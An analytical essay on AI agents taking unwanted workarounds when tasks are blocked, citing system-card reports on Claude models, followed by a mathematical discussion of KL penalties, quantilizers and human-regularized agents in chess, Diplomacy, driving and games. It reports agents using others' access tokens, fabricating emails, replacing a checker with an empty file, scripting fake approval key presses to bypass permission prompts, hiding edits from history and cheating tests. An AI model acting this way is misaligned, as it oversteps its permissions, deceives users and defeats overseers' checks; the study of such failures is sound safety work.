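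Anthropic assesses two kinds of workaround separately. It describes those planted in the test as egregious, and uses "over-eagerness" for others that the agent adopts without asking and that the user probably did not intend. Opus 4.6 used the planted workarounds slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but used the other kind more often.

Some of these workarounds look entirely human. In one task, Opus 4.6 was asked to forward an email that was not in the inbox. It sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it. In another, it was asked to tag an issue (an entry in a software project's list of problems) in a repository that did not exist. It created the repository, added an issue and tagged that. A person could do all of this by clicking and typing, so comparing the agent's actions with an employee's would reveal little wrong. The agent's mistake was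 to invent what was missing instead of telling the user.

Other workarounds were ones that few people would use. When a web page was broken, Opus 4.6 frequently ran JavaScript or called an API that the researchers had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the GUI. A booking made this way might be exactly what the user wanted, whereas the invented email is wrong however the agent sends it. The over-eagerness rate counts both, so it doesn't measure how often agents leave the human route.

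The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request. A neutral prompt didn't mention workarounds, another encouraged them, and a third discouraged them. These conditions correspond roughly to the grades of permission for shortcuts: unmentioned, tolerated and forbidden. A workaround under the encouraging prompt mainly shows that the agent can find one. Under the neutral prompt, it shows what the agent does without a rule about workarounds. Under the discouraging prompt, it shows that the agent is disobeying an instruction.

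### Results for three models

Opus 4.6 was over-eager more often than earlier Claude models and, unlike them, remained so when the system prompt discouraged workarounds. Anthropic found that prompting reduced some of this excess initiative in programming work, and it changed Claude Code, its programming tool, accordingly. Prompting did not reduce it in GUI tasks.

Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a somewhat less capable model, reported an even higher rate of such workarounds by default, including the invented email. This time a system prompt discouraging them helped, and Anthropic wrote that it "could easily mitigate" the behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 did well in a separate set of more than a hundred programming scenarios, where it flagged risks and asked for confirmation more carefully than Opus 4.6. A developer who tested only programming tasks would therefore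 have overestimated its restraint when using a graphical interface.

Anthropic used an updated version of the test for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in the spring, and stated explicitly that the agent should return to the user, explain the problem and ask what to do. Mythos Preview used workarounds less often than either earlier model and responded better to the prompt discouraging them. It still made some of the same mistakes, such as creating a missing issue so it could tag it.

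Anthropic published the rates as a chart. *Reward Hacking*, a page in an independent wiki about the system card, gives these readings:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Discouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Anthropic's written account supports the ranking, but the exact percentages depend on the wiki's reading of the chart. The discouraging prompt made a difference to Sonnet 4.6, but the model still used a workaround in 20.6% of runs on this version of the test, according to a companion page, *Section 4a*.

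Opus 4.6 apparently used more workarounds when told not to. The difference of 7.6 points may be chance, but the figures give no sign that the instruction helped. For Mythos Preview, the instruction cut the rate by about 70%. Suppose an agent meets ten blocked tasks like these and its behaviour on each is independent of the others. The chance that Mythos Preview uses at least one workaround is then

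$$1 - (1 - 0.133)^{10} \approx 0.76$$

under the neutral prompt, and about 0.32 under the discouraging one. For Opus 4.6 under the discouraging prompt it is about 0.98.

A broader test gave a similar result. In Anthropic's automated audit, one AI model probes another's behaviour in simulated scenarios that Anthropic specified in advance, and a judge model scores the result. *Section 4a* gives Mythos Preview about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour in GUI settings, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the earlier models. The audit covers much more than blocked tasks, including users' requests for help with something harmful.

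Anthropic kept a separate evaluation of over-eager GUI behaviour for its next models. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions in general fell substantially, and that the model's alignment was similar to Mythos Preview's on most measures. This is encouraging, but it does not show that workarounds also fell, because an agent can invent an email without destroying anything.

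These are one company's tests of its own models, but OSWorld 2.0 reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also bypassed the visible interface. In those tasks, though, nobody had deliberately blocked the ordinary route.

### How far instructions curb workarounds

Anthropic's programming version of the test gives more evidence on instructions. The agent receives a programming problem that it cannot solve honestly, and it can either say so or cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the particular test cases. The discouraging prompt asks for a general solution and tells the agent to report a problem that is unreasonable. *Reward Hacking* gives the rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the technology site All Things How gives those for Opus 4.7:

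| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 cheated equally often by default, but with the instruction, Opus 4.6 cheated three times as often as Opus 4.7. How an agent behaves without a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow one. A company choosing an agent needs to test it both with and without rules, because managers will not foresee every obstacle and will want the agent to obey the rules they do write.

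The size of the effect also depends on how the test is run. Anthropic's February report gave Opus 4.6 a cheating rate of 50% without the instruction and 23% with it on the original version. The instruction appeared to halve cheating then, but reduced it by only a sixth in the later figures, so small differences between models on such tests should carry little weight.

The wording of a policy can also affect whether an agent works around it. In a customer-service test, the policy barred a certain modification, and Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make it for the customer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped using the loophole once the policy included an explanation that it was meant to prevent "any path to modification". The benchmark scored the indirect method as a failure, but Anthropic described it in a blog post as creative problem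 solving.

A rule for the spreadsheet agent could be narrow or broad in the same way. "Do not log in as anyone else" rules out using the borrowed password, but not using an undocumented command to edit a locked file. "Do not change a file that your account has no permission to change" rules out both, even if the person writing it does not know the command exists. The agent could still fill in a copy and present it as the original, so the company would also need a rule requiring the agent to report whatever it could not do.

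Anthropic also tried a much broader instruction in its programming scenarios. It told the model to stop and ask if anything seemed wrong, and to run only commands the user had explicitly requested. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview almost always avoided irreversible operations under this instruction. But an agent that followed it literally would need an employee's attention for nearly every step, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. The interruption may be worthwhile when a file could be lost permanently, but it would be wasteful when the agent only needs to read a column heading.

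Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour during reinforcement learning. In about 0.2% of training episodes, the model responded to a block by gaining access beyond what the task allowed. Sometimes it got from a restricted GUI to a command line, or recovered information deliberately hidden from it. Prompting models to avoid such actions was "not always effective".

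An earlier version of Mythos Preview also tried to get around an automatic check in Claude Code that had stopped it from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request for permissions and tried again. Another check stopped the second attempt.

### Workarounds in ordinary work

Anthropic's staff used these models for everyday programming before release and reported what went wrong. In one case, similar to the borrowed password in the spreadsheet example, a user asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model had no login for the site. It searched an internal system, found an access token, which works like a password for programs, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. Anthropic says the model knew the token belonged to somebody else.

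In another case, Opus 4.6 needed information from the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to search it. It found a Slack token and used it to post a question from the user's account to an automated helper in a public channel. The user had given the model broad permissions, so the breach is less clear than in the first case. The user could have posted the same question, but had not approved this message, and colleagues reading the channel would have thought the user wrote it.

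Opus 4.6 also turned on a setting so that it could use an internal tool in an unsupported way. The setting's name included a warning that people could be fired for using it for other purposes. The model had to write out this warning to turn the setting on, so it could not have missed the rule the way a new employee might miss one in a long manual. Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly. For example, Anthropic reports that it got past a code-formatting check by replacing the checking program with an empty file.

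The clearest case of an agent using a human action to defeat a human safeguard comes from earlier versions of Mythos Preview. One version started a second agent that had to ask for permission before running certain commands. The model then wrote a script that simulated the key press for "approve" whenever the question appeared. The key press was meant to show that a person had agreed, but the simulated one looked the same as a person's.

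Anthropic used automated monitoring to check internal use of Mythos Preview and found that the model tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. These attempts were most common when the model lacked access that the task required, or when a fault stopped it from working. This supports the idea behind the test, that workarounds tend to appear when tasks are blocked.

That rate is far below the 13.3% in the GUI test, mainly because it is measured per response. One task can take hundreds of responses, and most tasks are never blocked. In the test, every task is blocked and a workaround is readily available. To estimate how often workarounds would occur in an office, the company would need to know how often its own tasks are blocked. If 2% of requests were blocked and the agent used a workaround in 13.3% of those, workarounds would occur in about one in 380 requests.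 The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the obstacles in the test were designed to tempt the agent.

Some earlier versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. In one case, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic estimates that such concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions and found no clear case in the final version. Even a very low rate matters, because supervisors rely on records like the project history to learn which route the agent took.

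Before releasing Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic kept it out of the company's programming tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen kinds of check. These did not reveal the worst behaviour, which emerged only later, in monitored use. Anthropic says this is partly because such behaviour is rare and partly because its automated auditor has difficulty simulating long working sessions. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. From signals inside the network, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of the conversations in its main audit. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the published rates of such behaviour are too low.

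In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that the most concerning behaviour is still hard to identify reliably in testing before release, and that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company continues to expand its alignment training, but describes the work as "unsettled science".

### What might cause the habit

In the incidents Anthropic studied, the models were trying to complete the user's task by means the user did not want. Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were pursuing hidden aims of their own, and is fairly confident that such aims do not explain the behaviour.

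Failing to notice the rule does not fully explain the habit either. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions, it regularly found patterns associated with rule violation, security risk and concealment, sometimes when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. This evidence is indirect because researchers have to interpret what each pattern represents, but it fits the cases in which the model acknowledged a rule and then broke it.

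Persistence is part of the explanation. *Reward Hacking* describes a case in which Mythos Preview's command-line tool returned no output. The model made 847 consecutive attempts to get round the fault, using increasingly exotic methods, and wrote in one comment, "This is getting desperate". The problem Anthropic's staff reported most often with the final model was a milder form of this, in which it met an obstacle and kept trying when it should have waited for a person. The same persistence is useful when the obstacle is a misplaced menu, so to behave well an agent has to distinguish accidental obstacles from those that somebody put there for a reason.

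Training on results could strengthen this habit, because a workaround that produces the required end state earns the reward. *Reward Hacking* reports that researchers compared Mythos Preview before and after post-training. Of the kinds of misbehaviour they measured, cheating on tasks increased the most, and they traced at least part of the change to specific training data that had reinforced related behaviour. Anthropic has since renewed efforts to remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. The comparison covers cheating in general, so it does not show how much post-training contributes to on-screen workarounds.

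In a small pilot using a spreadsheet program, Opus 4.6 helped with some harmful requests that it rarely or never helped with in text conversations. Anthropic took this as a sign that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in GUI settings. This could explain why a discouraging prompt worked for Opus 4.6 in programming but not in GUI tasks, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.6 had similar training and responded to the prompt in both.

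Opus 4.6 may also have picked up some of its workarounds by imitating people, since people borrow passwords and programmers exchange advice on getting round broken web pages. It learned from public web pages, data from contractors and consenting users, and material that Anthropic generated, followed by reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. The results therefore cannot show whether an agent trained only on recordings of careful employees would use fewer workarounds.

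Researchers could separate these causes by training three copies of one base model, the first on recordings of employees, the second on the end state alone, and the third on both, and then giving all three the same blocked tasks. The recordings would need to include employees who come across a locked file. If an employee messages the file's owner to ask for access, a cloned agent has an example of restraint to copy.

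## Training for results while staying close to human behaviour

A company may want an agent that fills the blank cells in B1:E30 more reliably than its employees do, but in roughly the same way. The usual compromise is to reward results and penalise departures from human behaviour, because cloning alone does not reward finishing the task and training on results alone allows any method that works.

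### What the penalty selects

Treat each route through the task as a single choice $a$. Let $\pi_E(a)$ be the share of people who take it and $R(a)$ its average reward. Training then looks for the policy that makes this quantity largest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[R(a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from people. To find the best policy, define

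$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_E(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \pi_E(a')\, e^{R(a')/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_E(a)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the whole objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Each route's share is its share among people multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

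Suppose the spreadsheet is online and 90% of employees copy and paste through the menus, which works 60% of the time. Another 9.99% use the formula trick, which works 90% of the time. One in 10,000 sends a request to a hidden endpoint, which always works. The agent's shares depend on $\beta$ as follows:

| Route | Share among people | Reward | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
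| Menus | 90% | 0.6 | 87% | 31% | about 0% |
| Formula trick | 9.99% | 0.9 | 13% | 69% | 87% |
| Hidden endpoint | 0.01% | 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 13% |

At $\beta = 1$ the agent behaves almost exactly like the employees. At 0.1 it mostly uses the formula trick, the better of the two common human methods, and it uses the endpoint about once in 530 attempts. At 0.02 it uses the endpoint about once in eight attempts. With these numbers, the formula trick is the most common method for any $\beta$ between about 0.014 and 0.14, and the endpoint is the most common below that range.

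The average reward is 0.63 for the employees and 0.64, 0.81 and 0.91 for the three agents. A developer who adjusted $\beta$ using only the success rate would therefore keep lowering $\beta$, and would see no sign of a problem when the agent started using the endpoint.

### Rare is not the same as forbidden

The KL penalty, which penalises unusual actions more heavily, works better than some simpler limits. If a developer instead let the agent shift up to 10% of its attempts from one route to another, with no further conditions, the agent would shift all 10% to the endpoint, however unusual that was. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, under any such limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely. With the KL penalty, the agent can favour a common action over an unusual one with a slightly higher reward.

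But how rarely people use a method is a poor guide to whether it is allowed. Suppose one employee in 10,000 does a task with a harmless Python script, one in 10,000 does it by logging in with a colleague's password, and both methods always work. The formula gives the two methods equal probability at every $\beta$. If one employee in 100 borrowed a password, the agent would do so 100 times as often as it ran the script.

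To separate the two, the developer has to specify what the agent is permitted to do. If an attempt that uses a borrowed password scores 0 instead of 1, its share relative to the script falls by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.1$. This works only if the scoring program can detect the login. The developer could also keep stored passwords out of the agent's reach.

A route that no person ever takes has a human probability of zero, so the trained agent never takes it either, whatever its reward. This rules out new ways to cheat, but it also rules out using the "fill_blank_down" tool, which a developer might supply precisely because people have nothing like it.

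Even this rule holds only for one direction of the KL divergence. Some systems use $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$ instead, the direction that appears in cloning. It charges the agent for neglecting what people do, but sets no special price on doing something new. Suppose 90% of people use the menus, 10% use the formula trick and nobody uses the endpoint, with the same rewards as before. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives the two human routes

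$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.6} = 0.225 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{1 - 0.9} = 0.1$$

The remaining 67.5% goes to the endpoint, which would get nothing with the penalty in the first direction. With the penalty in the second direction, $\beta$ would have to be above about 0.31 to keep the endpoint at zero. Two developers who both report "a KL penalty towards human behaviour" may therefore have trained agents with very different limits.

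### Human moves and strong moves in chess

Chess is a convenient place to measure likeness and success separately, because websites record people's games by the hundred million and programs play far better than any person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, checked how often a program chose the move that a person had made in the same position:

| Program | Source of its play | Human moves matched |
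|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Expert rules and deep search | 33–41% |
| Leela | Games against itself | Up to 46% |
| Maia | Predicting people's moves | 46–53% |

The chess engines Stockfish and Leela are built to win, whereas Maia is built to imitate human players. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in a narrow band of ratings. Each network predicted moves best for players rated near its band, so a developer can choose which level of player to imitate.

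Chess sites weaken Stockfish for ordinary opponents by limiting how far it looks ahead. This makes it lose more often, but it doesn't make its moves more human. The versions that looked furthest ahead were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Likewise, an office agent with the same success rate as an employee could fail on quite different spreadsheets from the ones the employee gets wrong.

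Maia picks a move without searching through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added such a search, its match rate with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. The drop came from the search settings rather than from a direct conflict between playing well and playing like a person. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues pulled the search more strongly towards the moves Maia predicted people would make. The Maia network for players rated about 1900 matched 53.2% of their moves without search, 54.3% when search had moderate influence, and 52.4% when it had too much. For players rated about 1100, the best setting added only 0.2 percentage points.

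Search also made the programs much stronger. Without it, the 1900 network plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, except in very fast games. With search tuned to stay close to human moves, the chess and Go programs won more than 85% of games against the same networks playing without search. Jacob and colleagues didn't test the programs against people.

Their explanation is that strong players plan ahead, so a network that can't plan is both weaker and less like them. Weak players plan less, which would explain why search barely helped to predict their moves. Some optimisation for results can therefore improve fidelity when it gives the clone an ability that it lacked and the demonstrators had. Fidelity stops improving once the agent plans better than the demonstrators did.

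Later chess models imitate more of how people play. *Maia-2* (2024) covers the whole range of skill with a single network, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. In the terms used for office agents, thinking time is part of manner, which comparing moves does not measure.

### Why likeness pays when other people are involved

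An agent can ignore human habits and still win at chess, but in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory, a player who cannot cooperate with others usually does badly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. An agent that learned only by playing copies of itself may develop signals that no person understands.

Jacob and colleagues built a method for this game called piKL, which chooses moves to maximize $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$. Here $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$, and $\tau$ is a network trained to imitate people. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitating network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. At $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search with no penalty and predicted human orders about 6%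 better.

They also report that the direction of the KL divergence made little difference in their applications. But their Diplomacy agent considered at most 30 likely moves per player, drawn from the imitating network. That list already excluded most moves people would never make, so the result does not apply to an office agent that can type any command.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the penalty during reinforcement learning as well. Its agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the other players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it draws their $\lambda$ from values between 0.0001 and 0.1. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses 0.0001, the weakest penalty in that range. Much of the human data is therefore used to predict other players, while Diplodocus itself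 has considerable freedom to pursue a high score.

Four agents played 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human penalty | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
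| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human penalty | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Reward only, against imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even BRBot, but its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

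Bakhtin and colleagues also measured how well each agent predicted human moves during training. DORA and a related agent that started from imitation both drifted away from human play, while Diplodocus-High stayed accurate as its score rose. This matters for office agents, which commonly learn first from examples and then from results. Starting with human examples does not keep an agent close to human behaviour unless later training also constrains it.

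How much of this applies to filling in a spreadsheet depends on who else uses the file. Unusual behaviour doesn't harm cooperation if nobody else uses it, but colleagues who do may rely on habits such as updating the shared log.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving is closer to office work, in that the agent has its own task but must share the road. In Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, the reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise. A crash simply ended the attempt. They cloned a reference policy from 30 minutes of recorded driving and added a small penalty for departing from it. Then they put each agent into 10,000 new traffic scenes in which the other vehicles replayed human drives:

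| Training | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Reward only | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Reward with human penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The agent with the penalty reached its goal most often and crashed about half as often as the agent trained on reward alone. This is partly because self-play drivers can expect every other car to behave like them. They may drive closer together than people would tolerate, and they rely on adjustments that a recorded human driver doesn't make.

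When the agents drove only with copies of themselves in the training scenes, the penalty brought their paths 60% closer to the recorded human ones and lowered the share of goals reached by only about one percentage point. The agents also did not reproduce many of the faults in their reference. Replaying the recorded actions takes a car off the road more than 12% of the time, because the steering had to be estimated from the car's positions, but the trained agents left the road in only 2–4% of their attempts in this setting.

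The 2024 simulator was slow, which limited training to about 140 million steps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained on 20 billion, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. They also penalised collisions and leaving the road in the reward. They compared their agents with SMART, a leading imitation model which had further training in simulation to keep it near the recorded drives:

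| Training | Human driving used | Collisions the agent caused | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Reward with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The most realistic driver caused more than twice as many collisions as the one trained with the penalty. More human data did not make the penalised agent more realistic, which suggests that the quality of the cloned reference was the limit. The penalty also made the agent leave the road slightly more often, in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. In 200 especially difficult scenes, agents trained with the penalty still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

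The penalty also slowed the agents down. They took an average of 64 steps to finish, compared with 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, for agents trained on reward alone, which had learned to rush because later rewards were discounted. With the penalty, the cars kept longer distances, stopped cutting in and gave way at junctions, although no one had written a reward for any of these behaviours.

A small amount of data taught the driving agents both manner and restraint, in the terms used for office agents. But giving way is easy to learn from recordings because drivers do it constantly and it shows up as an action, unlike leaving a colleague's password alone. The driving agents could also choose only combinations of steering and acceleration that a person could use. Both studies measured the penalty as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$, which is less risky for these agents than for one that could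 discover a hidden endpoint.

### Copying the movements and learning the plan

Another way to combine the two standards is to apply them at different levels. *Towards Building Human-like Smart Agents in Modern 3D Video Games* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does this for the shooting game PUBG Mobile. A lower network learns short sequences of actions from people. An upper network learns which sequence to use next through reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from what people choose in the same situation.

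They ran 1,000 rounds against the game's built-in opponents. Thirty experienced players and developers watched the agents and sorted their conduct into categories, such as moving backwards for no reason. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Cloning | Reward, with penalties for unhuman conduct | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 82.4% | 95% | 100% |
| Moving backwards for no reason | 1,210.0 | 353.3 | 23.6 |
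| Getting stuck | 173.7 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Sprinting outside a fight | 13.1 | 70.6 | 115.9 |

All three kinds of behaviour counted against an agent. The clone was trained only to copy people, but it was the least human in most respects because it got stuck against walls when it drifted into unfamiliar positions. The two-level agent was better on most measures but sprinted far more outside fights. This is a brief, early study, and the opponents were programs, so the agent's perfect win rate is weak evidence of how it would do against people.

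An office version could learn sequences such as opening Paste Special and ticking the option to skip empty cells, then learn by reward how to combine them. It could find a new order of steps, but it could not write a Python script unless some employee had written one. The agent would therefore work much as people do, with some freedom in how it completed a task. This would not make it more restrained, because typing a password is also something people ordinarily do.

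### Limiting how much more often an action can happen

A KL penalty limits the agent's average distance from human behaviour, but it puts no fixed limit on how many times more often the agent takes a particular action than people do. In the three-route example at $\beta = 0.02$, the agent used the endpoint almost 1,300 times as often as the employees did.

This is especially dangerous when the scoring program can make very large errors. Suppose the agent moves 1% of its attempts to an action that people take once in 10,000, which adds only about 0.036 to the KL divergence. If a fault gives that action a score of 1,000, the average score rises by about 10, which easily outweighs the penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses this problem for rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous, and notes that a bounded reward can prevent it. Many computer-use tasks have a maximum reward of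 1, so the same 1% of attempts could add no more than 0.01 to the average score. However, the agent could still earn full marks by a forbidden route.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which directly limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the method. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take. It ranks them by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random in the original proportions. At $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches 0 it gets closer to always taking the highest-ranked action anyone might take.

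The safety guarantee follows in two lines. Keeping a fraction $q$ and rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most $1/q$, so

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_E(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any harm the reward fails to count. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}\left[c(a)\right] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[c(a)\right]$$

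At $q = 0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times what people would cause, even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee earns a higher expected reward.

In the three-route example, the best tenth of human behaviour consists of the endpoint (0.01% of attempts) and the formula trick (9.99%). A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore uses the endpoint in 0.1% of attempts and the formula trick in 99.9%, for an average reward of 0.90. If each use of the endpoint does £10,000 of damage, the expected damage per attempt is £1 for the employees, £10 for the quantilizer and about £1,290 for the agent with the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.02$. That agent's average reward is only 0.01 higher than the quantilizer's.

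A tenfold increase may be acceptable for a small harm but not for a rare disaster. If one employee in a million would wipe the company's records, the guarantee allows the quantilizer to do so once in 100,000 attempts. MIRI also warns about ordinary actions that tend to turn out very well or very badly. When people take such actions, large benefits that the reward doesn't include may offset their large mistakes, and the quantilizer could make the same mistakes without producing those benefits.

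Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If the agent quantilizes each step separately at $q = 0.1$, a particular pair of actions can become up to 100 times as likely as it is among people, and a particular sequence of 50 actions up to $10^{50}$ times, though no probability can exceed 1. The total harm still stays within ten times the human level if each action does its own separate harm, but it can exceed that limit if the harm depends on a combination of actions, such as several small changes to sharing settings that together make a private file public. Quantilizing whole attempts instead of single steps restores the tenfold limit for each attempt, but the agent then has to compare complete ways of doing the task before it starts.

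The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* argues that the method is worth using when the effects the reward leaves out can only be harmful and some fairly common human actions do much better than average. If those effects could be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only plain imitation gives any guarantee. The central assumption is that people don't often make the mistakes they forget to penalise in the reward. This is plausible for wiping records but less so for borrowing passwords. If one employee in 100 borrows a password and the attempt always succeeds, a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ may do so one time in ten.

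### When the human policy is itself a guess

All these calculations treat $\pi_E$ as known. In practice the developer has recordings and a network trained to predict them, and the network may miss much of what people do. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate players of the team game Bleeding Edge, using more than 7,900 hours of play. The people often worked together and varied widely in how much they fought or explored, while the agent mostly played alone and with little variation. A penalty that kept another agent close to this one would push it toward playing alone too.

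Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. If that version learned computer use mainly from other agents' runs, as several current systems did, the penalty keeps the model close to how those agents behave rather than how people do.

Cohen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can exploit a weakness in even a very careful imitator. Two different accounts of the employees can fit the recordings equally well. In one, they continue to work as they always have. In the other, they do the same until the spreadsheet program shows a dialogue box nobody has seen before, and then do whatever earns the highest score. An imitator that gives simpler explanations more weight will favour the first account, but it can't rule out the second. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it gets roughly a millionth of the first's weight.

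Even if the imitator gives the second account a probability of only one in a million, that may be enough for an agent trained on reward. The agent can wait for the new dialogue box and then act as that account predicts. This raises the KL divergence by at most about 14 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), and the increase happens only once. Recording more employees does not help as long as the dialogue box remains new. The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so it shows that this failure is possible but not how often it occurs in real networks.

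In their experiment, a milder version appeared in a real language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The student and the reference policy were both Mixtral, an openly available model. The agent could depart from the reference by a total of 10 or 20 nats over the conversation. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a safe reward of 0.5.

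Silence was unlikely under the reference model at first, so the agent used much of its allowance on the first few empty turns. After that, more silence was likely, and continuing used very little of the allowance. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained reference model better than the agent in 84.7% of comparisons with the smaller allowance and 88.7% with the larger one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. If they are right, the agent is further from real people than from the model of them.

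An office agent could take a shortcut in the same way. Opening a terminal may be very unlike an employee, but once it is open, each line of a script is quite predictable to a language model. If only one person in 10,000 takes a route, an agent that commits to it departs from human behaviour by 9.2 nats, which averages only 0.18 nats per step over 50 steps. Developers should therefore look at the total departure over a whole attempt, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, and at where in the attempt it arises.

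They also propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps every account of the employees that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two accounts of what an employee would do at the new dialogue box:

| Action | First account | Second account | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click Cancel | 70% | 60% | 60% |
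| Click OK | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Close the program | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 40% |

If the true account of the employees' behaviour is among those the cautious imitator keeps, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. An agent within a given KL distance of the imitator is then within that distance of the employees too, and it has zero probability of doing anything they would never do. The agent asks for help less often as it learns.

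Cohen and colleagues could not test this imitator because they had no practical way to build it. It would copy the employees' bad habits, and it would not use a helpful tool that none of them had used. A person who answers its requests could correct both problems by forbidding a common shortcut or approving a new tool.

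## Approving each step instead of copying it or scoring the result

A person who can approve a new tool when an agent asks about it could in principle rate everything the agent does. The agent would then take whichever action an informed overseer would rate highest, even if no person has ever taken it or could.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano described such agents in 2014 and called them approval-directed. At each step, the agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then picks the best:

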